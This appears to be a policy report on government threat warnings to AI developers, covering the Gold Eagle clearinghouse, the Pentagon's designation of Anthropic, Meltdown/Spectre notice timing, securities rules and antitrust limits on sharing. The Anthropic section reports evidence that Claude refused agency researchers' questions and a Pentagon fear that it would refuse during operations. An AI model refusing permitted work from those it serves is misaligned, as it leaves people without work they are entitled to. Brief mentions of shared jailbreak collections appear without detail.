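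The order required the Treasury to set up the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. When it launched, officials had not specified who would run it day to day or how they would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In August, CISA and the Treasury introduced software that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's standards then open a case on VINCE, the platform the agency already uses to coordinate disclosure of flaws, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

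The White House declined to name the companies in its AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, describing them as "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies", according to Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that the clearinghouse included developers of open-source AI models but did not specify which, Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part.

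WaterISAC, an information sharing center for water utilities, announced in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) that it is participating, and gave its members an email address for applying to join directly. A company can therefore apply, but neither the order nor the White House's announcement (2026) includes a test for admission, so a developer could not tell in advance whether it would qualify. If officials turned it away, it might not know whether they had admitted its rivals.

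A government has some reason to keep the membership private, since a list would show attackers which companies may know about unfixed flaws. That doesn't justify keeping the admission criteria private.

Selection also matters less for software flaws than for stolen weights. The obvious recipient of a warning about a flaw is whoever maintains the code, and everyone who uses the software can install the patch. Selection mainly affects who learns of the flaw before a patch exists. No patch can undo the theft of model weights, and the owner may be the only company that can find out how it happened.

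Gold Eagle could still help with part of the response to a theft. If a thief broke in through a flaw in software that several developers use, an agency could report the flaw to the clearinghouse and have it fixed without mentioning the theft. The agency can't do this yet in the five-developer case because it doesn't know how the thief got in.

The same order provides for "trusted partners", companies that would receive early access to the most capable models so they can improve their defenses. Developers and the government would choose them together. The order doesn't define "trusted", and it creates no right that an excluded company could enforce. A developer helping to choose might favor its own customers over companies that buy from a rival.

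### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over how the military could use its model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. After negotiations broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March 2026.

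The "supply-chain risk" designation lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, including work done by contractors and subcontractors. Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government more often applies the label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments.

Hegseth based the supply chain risk designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. One concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a national security system. In late August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on that law and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. The judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The court permanently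 barred the Pentagon from enforcing it.

The designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), remained. Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in early September that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that FASCSA is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one.

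According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and, because national security was at stake, resolved doubts about the law in the government's favor. The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said an operation under consideration would break Claude's terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority considered that concern reasonable. It also held that the law did not require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

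The two courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive. The California judge found that he had punished Anthropic for its public statements, while the majority in Washington concluded that the failed negotiations had prompted his decision.

The Pentagon's own NSA wanted to keep using Claude. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles personally approved the arrangement, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which relays a New York Times report. The intelligence agencies reportedly lacked enough of the newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, while Anthropic's Mythos model could run on older ones. The contract then under negotiation would have barred the model from processing Americans' data, and it reportedly omitted the "any lawful use" wording that had derailed the Pentagon talks.

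In June, however, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA had lost some of its access.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. While the request is pending, the FASCSA designation stands and the California court's injunction blocks the other designation.

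### Did the dispute affect threat warnings?

It is not known whether the dispute has affected threat warnings. Both designations concern what the Pentagon and its contractors may buy. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a detailed account of the two cases by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, doesn't mention any withheld warnings. But that is weak evidence, because a company that never received a warning may not know there was one.

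Anthropic and the government appear to have continued exchanging some security information. In a July report on Gold Eagle, four months after the designation, SC Media said Anthropic had promised federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence, but this would send information to the government, not to Anthropic. The September advisory on distillation listed Claude among the targeted models, but any company could read it. Neither the promise nor the advisory shows whether an agency would call Anthropic about a suspected theft.

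A developer that lost all its military work could also lose access to the Pentagon's program for defense contractors and to the NSA's free services, even if no official meant to cut it off from warnings. It would then depend on an agency head to grant the exception that the June memorandum allows.

### The case for a small circle

An agency may tell a small group things it would withhold from a large one. Officials who know the recipients can pass on a rough early report and explain how much of it they doubt. A company that trusts the officials can admit that it has lost its logs or doesn't know who has access to its model weights. Both sides also know whom to call when a warning is urgent.

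The government's experience supports some of this. The Pentagon's 2011 filtering trial started small and grew after evaluators judged the carriers trustworthy. CISA's ransomware program is evidence that personal trust gets warnings out quickly, but also that a program can be fragile when it depends on one person's contacts. A White House official quoted by Gold said that government and industry engineers at Gold Eagle work as a team to rank and fix flaws. That would be hard to do with every company that might benefit.

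Sometimes an agency will warn no one unless it can limit the warning to a few firms. If it learned of the stolen weights from a single human source inside the foreign military unit, it might be willing to tell two companies it knows well but not five. A rule requiring it to tell all five could then leave the weights' owner without any warning.

### When the agency distrusts the likely victim

The five-developer case shows how much these benefits are worth. In that case, warning the owner was worth 100 points, and each company warned added 8 points of harm. Suppose a trusted company adds only 4 points, because it is less likely to leak or misuse the warning, and a distrusted one adds 12.

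Under a trusted-firm rule, if the agency distrusts C and E, it warns A, B and D. It then has an 80 percent chance of reaching the owner and a score of 80 − 12 = 68. If it distrusts only A, it warns the other four, but its chance of reaching the owner drops to 50 percent and its score to 50 − 16 = 34.

The agency could also set a lower threshold for warning companies it trusts. It would warn a trusted company if there were more than a 4 percent chance that the company was the owner, and a distrusted one if the chance were more than 12 percent.

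| Companies the agency distrusts | Warn only trusted companies | Let trust set the required odds |
|---|---|---|
| C and E | 68 | 71 |
| A | 34 | 72 |

Warning only trusted companies loses little of the value when the distrusted companies are unlikely to be the owner, but more than half of it when the agency distrusts the most likely owner. Leaving A out would make sense only if warning it did more than 50 points of harm, over four times the harm assumed for a distrusted company.

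If the agency distrusts A, a duty to include A might sometimes lead it to warn nobody. That would change this result only if it happened more than 53 percent of the time, in which case warning only the other four would be better on average.

The numbers are invented, but they suggest that an agency should use trust to decide close cases. A company with a 10 percent chance of being the owner would get the warning only if the agency trusted it. If the agency distrusts a company that is more likely to be the victim, it can still tell the company to preserve its logs and check who can access its weights, while leaving out details that might expose a source.

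### When exclusion becomes leverage

Officials who can remove a company from a list of warning recipients can also threaten to do so. Anthropic made a similar argument about contracts in its request for a rehearing, saying that the appeals ruling left American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026).

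Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They wrote that the ruling would give administrations "authorization to punish any company that falls out of favor", MeriTalk reported. They had served under presidents of both parties, although the best-known signatories, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, worked for Democrats. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI.

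The Pentagon may have a good reason to avoid a model that could refuse an order during an operation. But an official who removed the model's developer from a warning list for that reason would be applying the wrong test, because the risk of refusal has no bearing on whether the developer would keep a warning secret.

The appeals court's reasoning also gives officials broad discretion. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude once it was in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Other frontier developers also train their models and could update them, so the same reasoning could apply to almost all of them, and officials would effectively decide which ones to exclude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA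 Designation* suggested that the ruling could let officials use a law associated with hostile suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

A comparison with OpenAI makes the standard harder to understand. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two companies' contracts may differ in an important way, such as who decides whether a use is allowed. But another developer could not tell from these two cases what it can refuse without losing the Pentagon's trust.

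Officials probably wouldn't completely withhold a warning about stolen weights to punish a developer, because that would also help the foreign state that has them. The NSA's continued interest in Claude shows that parts of the government will work with a company that others have blacklisted. It is more plausible that officials would call late or give a vaguer warning, and the company would struggle to prove that either was deliberate. Anthropic could challenge its designation because Hegseth had announced it. If officials quietly dropped a company from a list of recipients, the company might never learn that it had something to challenge.

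### What criteria, review and appeal would change

Published criteria would let a company qualify before anyone attacks it, and would make it harder for officials to find a reason for excluding it afterward. For warnings about model theft, a company could be required to:

- name someone whom officials can reach at any hour without using the company's own network;
- sign a confidentiality agreement that doesn't depend on any sale to the government;
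- keep warnings away from staff who sell its products or plan strategy against rivals;
- show that no hostile government controls it.

A company's contracts, its policy on military uses and its public criticism of the government would not count. Failing one of the first three tests would affect how much detail the company received, but an agency could still warn it if it was a likely victim.

Officials should also establish their reasons before they exclude a company. The former officials argued that the Pentagon decided to exclude Anthropic and only later supplied its reasons. They said officials should first identify a specific threat, then assess the consequences and consider alternatives, and record their reasoning before acting. Before leaving a company off a warning list, an official would have to record what the company had done wrong, such as leaking an earlier warning, and explain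 why giving it less detail would not solve the problem. Somebody who does not negotiate contracts with the company should then review the decision, a separation of roles like the one in the directive on threats to life.

An appeal would have to be much faster than a lawsuit. Anthropic won its injunction in California nearly six months after Hegseth's determination. By then, a developer that keeps its logs for 90 days could have lost the evidence of a theft. A developer should therefore stay on the list while it appeals. If the government had evidence that the company's contact was working for the thief, it could immediately switch to another contact there.

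Companies can't appeal being left out of warnings they don't know about. An inspector general with access to the secret reports could check each year which companies the agencies had warned, how quickly, and whether they had treated companies in political disputes differently. The inspector general could report the results to Congress in secret and publish only the totals.

These protections would also need consequences when officials violate them. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court held that the Pentagon had failed to follow mandatory procedures before excluding the company, but treated the failure as harmless, according to Mondaq. Protections in a warning program created by executive order would probably be even weaker, since such orders usually state that they create no enforceable rights. Congress could instead pass a law that automatically returns a company to the list if officials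 miss a deadline or fail to give reasons.

More procedure could lead officials to skip the formal list and call the people they know. They would have less reason to do that if the criteria were short enough to check in an afternoon, and the inspector general's review could also cover informal calls.

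## Does an early warning give a company an edge over its rivals?

An early warning can give a company an edge, mainly by letting it repair its systems before its rivals know that anything is wrong. Unequal timing mostly harms the company that hears late, and only part of that harm becomes a gain for the company that hears first. A false alarm can even put the warned company behind its rivals. The best evidence comes from the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws, which the largest cloud companies learned about months before smaller ones.

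### What the warned company gains

A developer that learns how an intruder is getting in can fix the weakness before the intruder steals its model weights. Its rivals are no worse off than if the agency had warned nobody, so this benefit is a reason to warn more companies.

The developer also gains time. Once a flaw becomes public, any attacker can try to use it, so companies that have just learned of it must rush their repairs. A company that heard a month earlier can test its repair, install it overnight, and tell customers on the day of the announcement that they are already safe.

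If the warning names a victim, a rival could use it to gain at the victim's expense. The rival could mention the breach in a sales pitch, offer jobs to the victim's worried engineers, or launch a product while the victim is busy searching its logs.

Customers may also see early access to warnings as a sign of quality. If officials allowed it, a developer could advertise that access, as Lumen and Viasat did.

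Suppose developers B and C use the same remote-access software, and a foreign unit is exploiting a flaw in it. An agency tells B immediately, but C hears four weeks later, when the flaw becomes public. Until it fixes the flaw, each developer has a 1 percent chance per week of losing model weights worth $2 billion. B fixes it within two weeks without interrupting its service. C could have done the same with the same warning, but instead it has to shut down for three days, and some of its customers move to B.

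| Effect of telling C late | Cost to C | Gain to B |
|---|---|---|
| Two extra weeks at risk of theft | $40 million | none |
| Three-day shutdown | $60 million | none |
| Customers who switch | $30 million | $30 million |
| Total | $130 million | $30 million |

The figures are invented, but they show why an agency shouldn't look only at what B gains. Delaying B's warning in the name of fairness would remove B's advantage but leave both companies exposed, while warning C sooner would remove the advantage and save C $130 million.

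### When a warning sets a company back

Now suppose an agency wrongly tells A that a foreign state has stolen its weights. A disconnects its research cluster for ten days to search for an intruder. The idle computers cost $15 million a day, and the delay to A's next model costs another $100 million in sales. The false warning has cost A $250 million in total, while D has kept training.

If shutting down would save a developer $1 billion when the theft is real, it is worthwhile when the chance of theft is above 25 percent. In the five-developer case, A, with a 50 percent chance, should shut down, but B, with a 20 percent chance, should not. A lighter response, such as saving the logs and searching them while training continues, might cost $20 million and save $500 million if the theft is real. That would be worthwhile above a 4 percent chance, so even E should do it.

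An agency can therefore reduce the harm from false alarms by stating how confident it is and suggesting steps that match that confidence. It should also consider whether someone planted the evidence, because a foreign state that wanted to slow the leading American developer might find it easier to fake a theft than to carry one out.

### Who heard about Meltdown and Spectre, and when

Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in processor design that let a program read memory it should not access. Cloud companies were especially exposed because their customers share machines, and one customer might have been able to read another's passwords.

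Google's security research team, Project Zero, reported the flaws to Intel in June 2017. The team normally gives manufacturers 90 days before it publishes, but it extended the deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies working on fixes, Intel (2018) told Congress in a letter. The news came out six days early, on 3 January, after outsiders noticed the preparations.

The approximate dates below come from Intel's letter and three news reports: Tung's *Meltdown-Spectre*, Edge's *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (2018), and The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018).

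| Who learned of the flaws | When |
|---|---|
| At least parts of Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft | June 2017 |
| Some developers of Linux, the operating system most cloud servers use | around late October |
| At least one group of computer makers | 29 November |
| Developers of FreeBSD, another free operating system | late December |
| Many smaller cloud companies, and the US government's computer emergency team (US-CERT) | 3 January 2018 |

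Companies, not a government, decided who got an early warning. Intel told selected customers about the flaws once the fixes were far enough along, and required them to keep quiet until 9 January. The Register, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said these customers included the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. The US Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news.

### What the smaller companies said

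Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of the Samsung-owned cloud company Joyent, complained to the Journal that "other folks had a six-month head start". That was true of Google, which found the flaws, and of at least parts of Amazon and Microsoft. Other customers that Intel chose to warn may have had much less time.

Another cloud company, DigitalOcean, told its customers on 3 January that Intel's embargo (the agreement to keep the flaws secret) had limited its ability to understand their effects, Tung reported. Linode (2018), a smaller host, said that hardware manufacturers had given it incomplete information, so it set up a channel to work with Scaleway, Packet and OVH. More than 25 second-tier providers eventually pooled what they knew, according to Digital Journal. DatacenterDynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre* reported that Amazon's cloud business,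 which had heard about the flaws early, later joined the effort to help.

Staff at Divio, which hosts websites, switched many systems to read-only mode until they could make repairs, according to Katie McLaughlin, an employee who spoke on a conference panel that Edge covered. Jonathan Corbet, who chaired the panel, said that warning only the largest cloud companies would put the others at a competitive disadvantage.

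Amazon, Google and Microsoft used their extra time to protect cloud customers before the flaws became public. The head start mainly saved the large companies from having to rush. It may have prevented few or no thefts, since Intel said it had seen no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws by then.

The large companies could also use their early warning in their marketing. In *Answering your questions about “Meltdown” and “Spectre”*, published that week, Google said its engineers had been at work since June and argued that public cloud customers were in many ways better protected than companies running their own data centers. Google had earned part of this advantage by paying the researchers who found the flaws, but a company that hears first because an official likes it has not earned its advantage in that way.

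Packet was left out of the early warning about Meltdown but still promoted itself. In *Love Thy Neighbor*, the company said that Meltdown did not directly affect its users because they never had to share a server.

### The congressional inquiry and the case for secrecy

On 24 January 2018, the House Energy and Commerce Committee announced that it had written to the chief executives of the seven companies that had known about the Spectre and Meltdown flaws since June. The letters, from four senior Republicans, asked why the companies had kept the flaws secret and when they had told US-CERT, according to CyberScoop's *Congress wants answers on embargo of Spectre and Meltdown information*. The lawmakers also asked whether anyone had considered the effects on infrastructure and other technology companies.

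SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reported that none of the seven companies had told US-CERT about Meltdown and Spectre before the news broke. The companies told lawmakers that they had followed standard industry practice.

Intel gave the fullest defense, saying that it had told only companies that could help protect users and had planned to brief governments before 9 January. It argued that telling more technology companies was unlikely to speed up the fixes and would have made a leak more likely. Kees Cook, a Google engineer on Corbet's panel, similarly said that the secret had held for six months, and that if it had come out in July 2017, everyone would have spent months without a fix.

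This defense is convincing for inventing a fix but less so for installing one. A small host could not have redesigned the Linux kernel, but it did have to update its servers. Intel had told large cloud companies about the fixes so that they could update theirs. The small hosts had to do the same work but had less buying power.

CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies coordinate the disclosure of flaws, also learned of these flaws from the news. Art Manion, an analyst there, told a Senate committee in July 2018 that the process had been "reasonably successful" but had arguably put too much weight on preventing a leak (Manion, 2018, *Written Testimony of Art Manion*). His center normally tells more companies and accepts a higher risk of a leak.

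Early notice did not guarantee a good fix, either. Microsoft had known about the flaws for months, yet Manion listed a Microsoft update that stopped some machines with AMD processors from starting and another that let any Windows 7 user read protected memory. Manion also listed an Intel update that made computers unstable.

Meltdown is good evidence about the value of repair time, but not about how companies exploit a rival's breach, because everyone had the same problem. An agency has less reason than Intel to favor big customers because it doesn't sell processors or cloud services, but it may buy AI from the developers it warns. Manion said that technology companies cited fairness as a reason not to tell governments early, since governments are both customers and regulators. A developer could likewise object that it is unfair for an agency to warn its own supplier first.

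### Did early notice win anyone business?

Neither Manion's testimony nor Intel's letter gives figures for customers won or lost. The complaints are good evidence that late notice meant extra work, but they don't show whether selective warning by a government changes market share, funding or contracts.

To measure that, a researcher would need the date on which each company received each warning. The researcher could then compare warned and unwarned companies on:

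- customers gained and lost each month;
- the timing and price of funding rounds;
- bids for contracts, including unsuccessful ones;
- days of interrupted service.

Comparing the growth of warned and unwarned companies would be misleading, because agencies tend to trust large, well-run companies that would probably have grown faster anyway. It would help to compare companies that narrowly met an eligibility rule with those that narrowly missed it. But there are only a few frontier developers, so one big contract could hide any effect of a warning.

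The Pentagon's program for defense contractors offers a larger sample. It widened eligibility in 2024, and federal contract awards are mostly public, so a researcher with the membership records could check whether newly eligible companies that joined later won more work than similar companies that narrowly failed to qualify. The companies that joined may have been more ambitious to begin with, so the researcher should also compare all newly eligible companies, whether or not they joined, with those that remained ineligible.

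### When the victim's shares are on the stock market

If a developer's shares trade publicly, a report that someone has stolen its weights is also financial news. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, valuing it at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed that day at just over $97. At that price the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, so a 5 percent fall on news of a theft would cost investors about $64 billion.

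Anthropic had told investors about the danger in general terms. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports its warning that nation-states or insiders could gain access to proprietary data, including information about its models. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also said people using false identities had already applied for jobs there, and that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff. Such statements do not protect a company that already knows of a theft, because describing the theft as a mere possibility can mislead investors.

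**The victim's duty to disclose.** A rule adopted by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2023 requires a listed company to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company must not unreasonably delay that decision. The Attorney General can postpone the report if publishing it would put national security or public safety at substantial risk.

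This rule is hard to apply to an uncertain warning. If an agency told A there was a 50 percent chance that a foreign unit had its weights, A would not know whether an incident had occurred. A public report might alarm investors over nothing or alert a real thief. Silence might look like concealment if the theft turned out to be real. The agency should therefore involve the Justice Department before it warns a listed developer, so that any request to delay the report is ready. An unlisted developer generally doesn't have to file such a report, so the same warning burdens it less.

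A developer that received a credible warning just before listing its shares might have to postpone the sale or tell investors. If the agency waited a week, the company could sell its shares without knowing about the threat, and the buyers would bear any loss that followed. An agency should neither hurry nor delay a warning because of a share sale.

US law generally forbids people from trading on important non-public information they received in confidence, which could include a threat warning. The engineers who search for an intruder may own shares, and The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day. A warned company should record who has read the warning and stop them from trading.

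Intel's experience shows how quickly an early warning can raise suspicion. Its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, sold shares and exercised options worth $39 million on 29 November 2017, while the flaws were still secret. Intel said the sale was unrelated to the flaws and followed a plan set in advance. But he had adopted the plan on 30 October, months after Google reported the flaws, according to Senator Jack Reed's *Senators Urge SEC, DOJ to Investigate Intel CEO’s Stock Sales*. BloombergQuint's *Intel CEO Krzanich's Stock Sales Seen Warranting SEC Examination* reported that in the previous three years he had issued his trading instructions between February and June.

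He seems to have gained little from the timing. BGR's *Intel Knew About Massive Chip Vulnerability* reports that he sold shares at $44.05 and $44.55, and that the stock traded at about $44.23 after the news. None of this shows that he broke the law, but a developer's executives would be wise not to adopt a new trading plan after a warning.

If an agency tells B about a theft from A, B's staff may also be tempted to trade in A's shares. A signed confidentiality agreement would make it much easier to show that they weren't allowed to. Without one, the SEC's fair disclosure rule wouldn't help, because it restricts what a listed company tells selected investors, not what an intelligence agency tells a company.

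Anthropic's case is more complicated because some of its rivals are also its investors. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the listing price. Both also supply it with computing power, and Anthropic warned investors that its large cloud providers compete with it, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If an agency warned Google as a host, Google would learn something important about a customer, a competitor and an investment. Its stake would give it a reason to keep quiet, since a 5 percent fall in the shares would cost it more than $5 billion. Google would also have a reason to sell before the news got out, so the host's security staff should not tell the people who manage its investments.

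### Making the timing fairer

Simultaneous release works well for indicators and software flaws. An agency can send them to every developer within the same hour, so no recipient gets a head start. Some developers would still react faster than others, because a startup may have nobody on duty at night.

Manion called fairness "desirable but difficult to achieve", since a coordinator will almost inevitably miss a company or keep others waiting for the slowest. With only a handful of developers, the agency should easily avoid missing one. Waiting is the bigger problem if one developer's weights are being stolen at that moment. The agency should call the likely victim immediately, then tell the others simultaneously.

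For flaws that take months to fix, a small group could develop the fix and everyone else could be told shortly before publication. That notice has to be long enough to leave time to prepare even if the news leaks. Microsoft has a program that gives some governments five days' notice of flaws, Manion noted. For Meltdown and Spectre, five days' notice would have come too late, because the news came out six days early. Two weeks' notice would have given the small hosts eight days to prepare.

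Withholding the victim's name protects the victim from rivals' sales staff and from traders. But with only five developers, a rival that knows it is not the victim has four candidates left. The size or structure of the stolen model might identify its owner, which is another reason to give such details only to the most likely owners. Everyone may also notice if one developer suddenly goes offline.

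Limits on use can cover what a rival works out for itself. A recipient would agree to keep warnings from its sales and strategy staff and not to use them for recruitment or trading. An agency would struggle to prove that a salesperson's hint came from a warning, but a record of everyone who read it would narrow the search. Large companies can restrict knowledge internally when they want to. Cook said that few people even within Google knew about the processor flaws, and that he needed approval before he could tell a colleague. Getting approval was somewhat difficult, so a company should agree in advance which engineers may see a warning.

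Publishing who was warned and when would let outsiders check whether an agency had favored anyone. Corbet asked the technology industry for such a timeline in January 2018, when some people at the conference said they still weren't allowed even to name the flaws. An agency could publish the dates of its warnings about ordinary indicators and flaws after 90 days. The dates of warnings about stolen weights might reveal to a foreign state when American intelligence had found the files, so only the inspector general should see those dates until the source no longer needs protection.

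## What may governments and rival developers lawfully share?

A developer that hears of an attack first could give up its head start by telling its rivals. American law clearly protects it when it shares technical signs of an attack. Protection is doubtful for exchanges about distillation, and the law does not protect discussions of business plans. Federal agencies have almost complete freedom to choose which companies they warn, and a company they leave out would probably lose if it sued.

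### Why antitrust law worries rivals who talk

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals who exchange information can reach such an agreement without stating it. Suppose developer A tells its four rivals that it will release its next model three months late because it is searching for an intruder. They now know they can keep prices up and take longer over their own models. With only five sellers, each can easily see whether the others are doing the same.

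Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Public safety is a weak defense even under that test, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A company that loses a private antitrust suit can owe three times the damage it caused, so company lawyers have good reason to be cautious.

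In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement that they did not consider antitrust "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They wanted to reassure companies whose lawyers had warned them against sharing threat information with competitors. The statement covers technical material such as indicators and defensive measures. A list of malicious addresses, for example, reveals nothing about a company's prices or plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the statement does not necessarily settle whether AI developers may coordinate the pace of their work or the timing of releases.

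The statement also binds nobody else, so a customer or a state attorney general could still sue. This is one reason Congress passed the 2015 sharing law 20 months later.

### What the 2015 sharing law exempts

Section 1503(e) of Title 6 of the U.S. Code exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. They must do so for a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting a computer system or the information on it. The exemption also covers state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones. Another section, *Protection from liability*, bars lawsuits over sharing or receiving indicators if the companies followed the law's rules.

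The law has several limits that matter to a warned developer:

- It does not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans, according to the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*.
- It leaves contracts and trade secret rights intact, so a developer that signed a confidentiality agreement with an agency must still keep to it.
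- Before sharing an indicator, a company must check for personal information that is unrelated to the threat and remove it.
- A company that receives an indicator must obey any lawful restriction the sender put on it.

The last of these could make the Traffic Light labels legally binding, which they are not on their own. If a court treated AMBER as a lawful restriction, a developer that forwarded an AMBER indicator to a rival would have violated the 2015 law's terms and might lose the law's protection.

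### A malicious address

Suppose an agency gives B the address of a server that the foreign military unit uses to control hacked machines, and allows B to share it. B can safely send the address to C, because the U.S. Code's definition of an indicator covers information needed to identify "malicious cyber command and control", which is what the server does.

Companies and agencies exchange such material routinely. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million unclassified indicators and defensive measures with private organizations in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017. These figures don't measure how useful the material was, but they do show that a lawyer who approves sharing one more address is following established practice.

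### A pattern of fraudulent accounts

Distillation is harder to fit into the law, which defines a "cybersecurity threat" as an action on or through a computer system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or its information. A distiller sends questions to a service meant to answer them. The definition also excludes any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service".

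A developer could reasonably reply that the invented identities and evasion of regional restrictions described in the September advisory look like more than a breach of consumer terms, and that business customers may not be using the service under those terms at all. A prompt that exposes a model's hidden reasoning might also count as "a method of defeating a security control", which the definition of an indicator includes. But Just Security considers the 2015 law too focused on traditional cybersecurity to cover current AI risks, and a cautious company lawyer could easily agree.

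Sharing the pattern of activity without identifying the account holders would help. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested exchanging network origins, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts (prompts turned into codes that companies can match without reading the text). A full list of suspicious account holders looks more like a customer list, which the exemption does not cover.

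Each developer should also decide for itself which accounts to close. If all five agreed to stop serving a particular reseller, the reseller could call it a boycott.

### A report that a rival's weights were stolen

The definition of an indicator includes the "actual or potential harm" from an incident and a description of the information taken. A can therefore tell B that someone may have copied A's weights, even before confirming the theft, if the purpose is to investigate the breach or protect B.

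B has less protection if it learned of the theft from an agency and wants to tell C. The definition covers only information necessary to describe or identify the threat or its effects. C needs to know how the intruder got in, but it can usually search its logs without knowing that the victim was A. The exemption does not apply if B's salespeople tell a customer about the theft, because they have no cybersecurity purpose.

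Losing the exemption wouldn't automatically make B's message an antitrust violation, because the Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade requires an agreement. B's more immediate problem would probably be its promise of confidentiality to the agency.

A should also limit what its own account includes. It can describe the intrusion and the stolen files, but the exemption would not cover telling rivals how long the theft will delay its next model.

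### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum's six members have a standing agreement for sharing information about flaws in models, attempts to gain unauthorized access to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). A warning about an intruder trying to steal model weights would fall under unauthorized access.

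Neither xAI (now SpaceXAI) nor any startup belongs to the Forum, so a warning that one member sends to all the others can still fail to reach some of the intruder's targets. The Forum has said it intends to test voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

Members have been much more hesitant about distillation. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified in 2026 that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify it, Just Security reported. They had not discussed how to counter it. Each developer sees only the accounts on its own service, so a distiller that spreads its queries over several services can look fairly harmless to each one.

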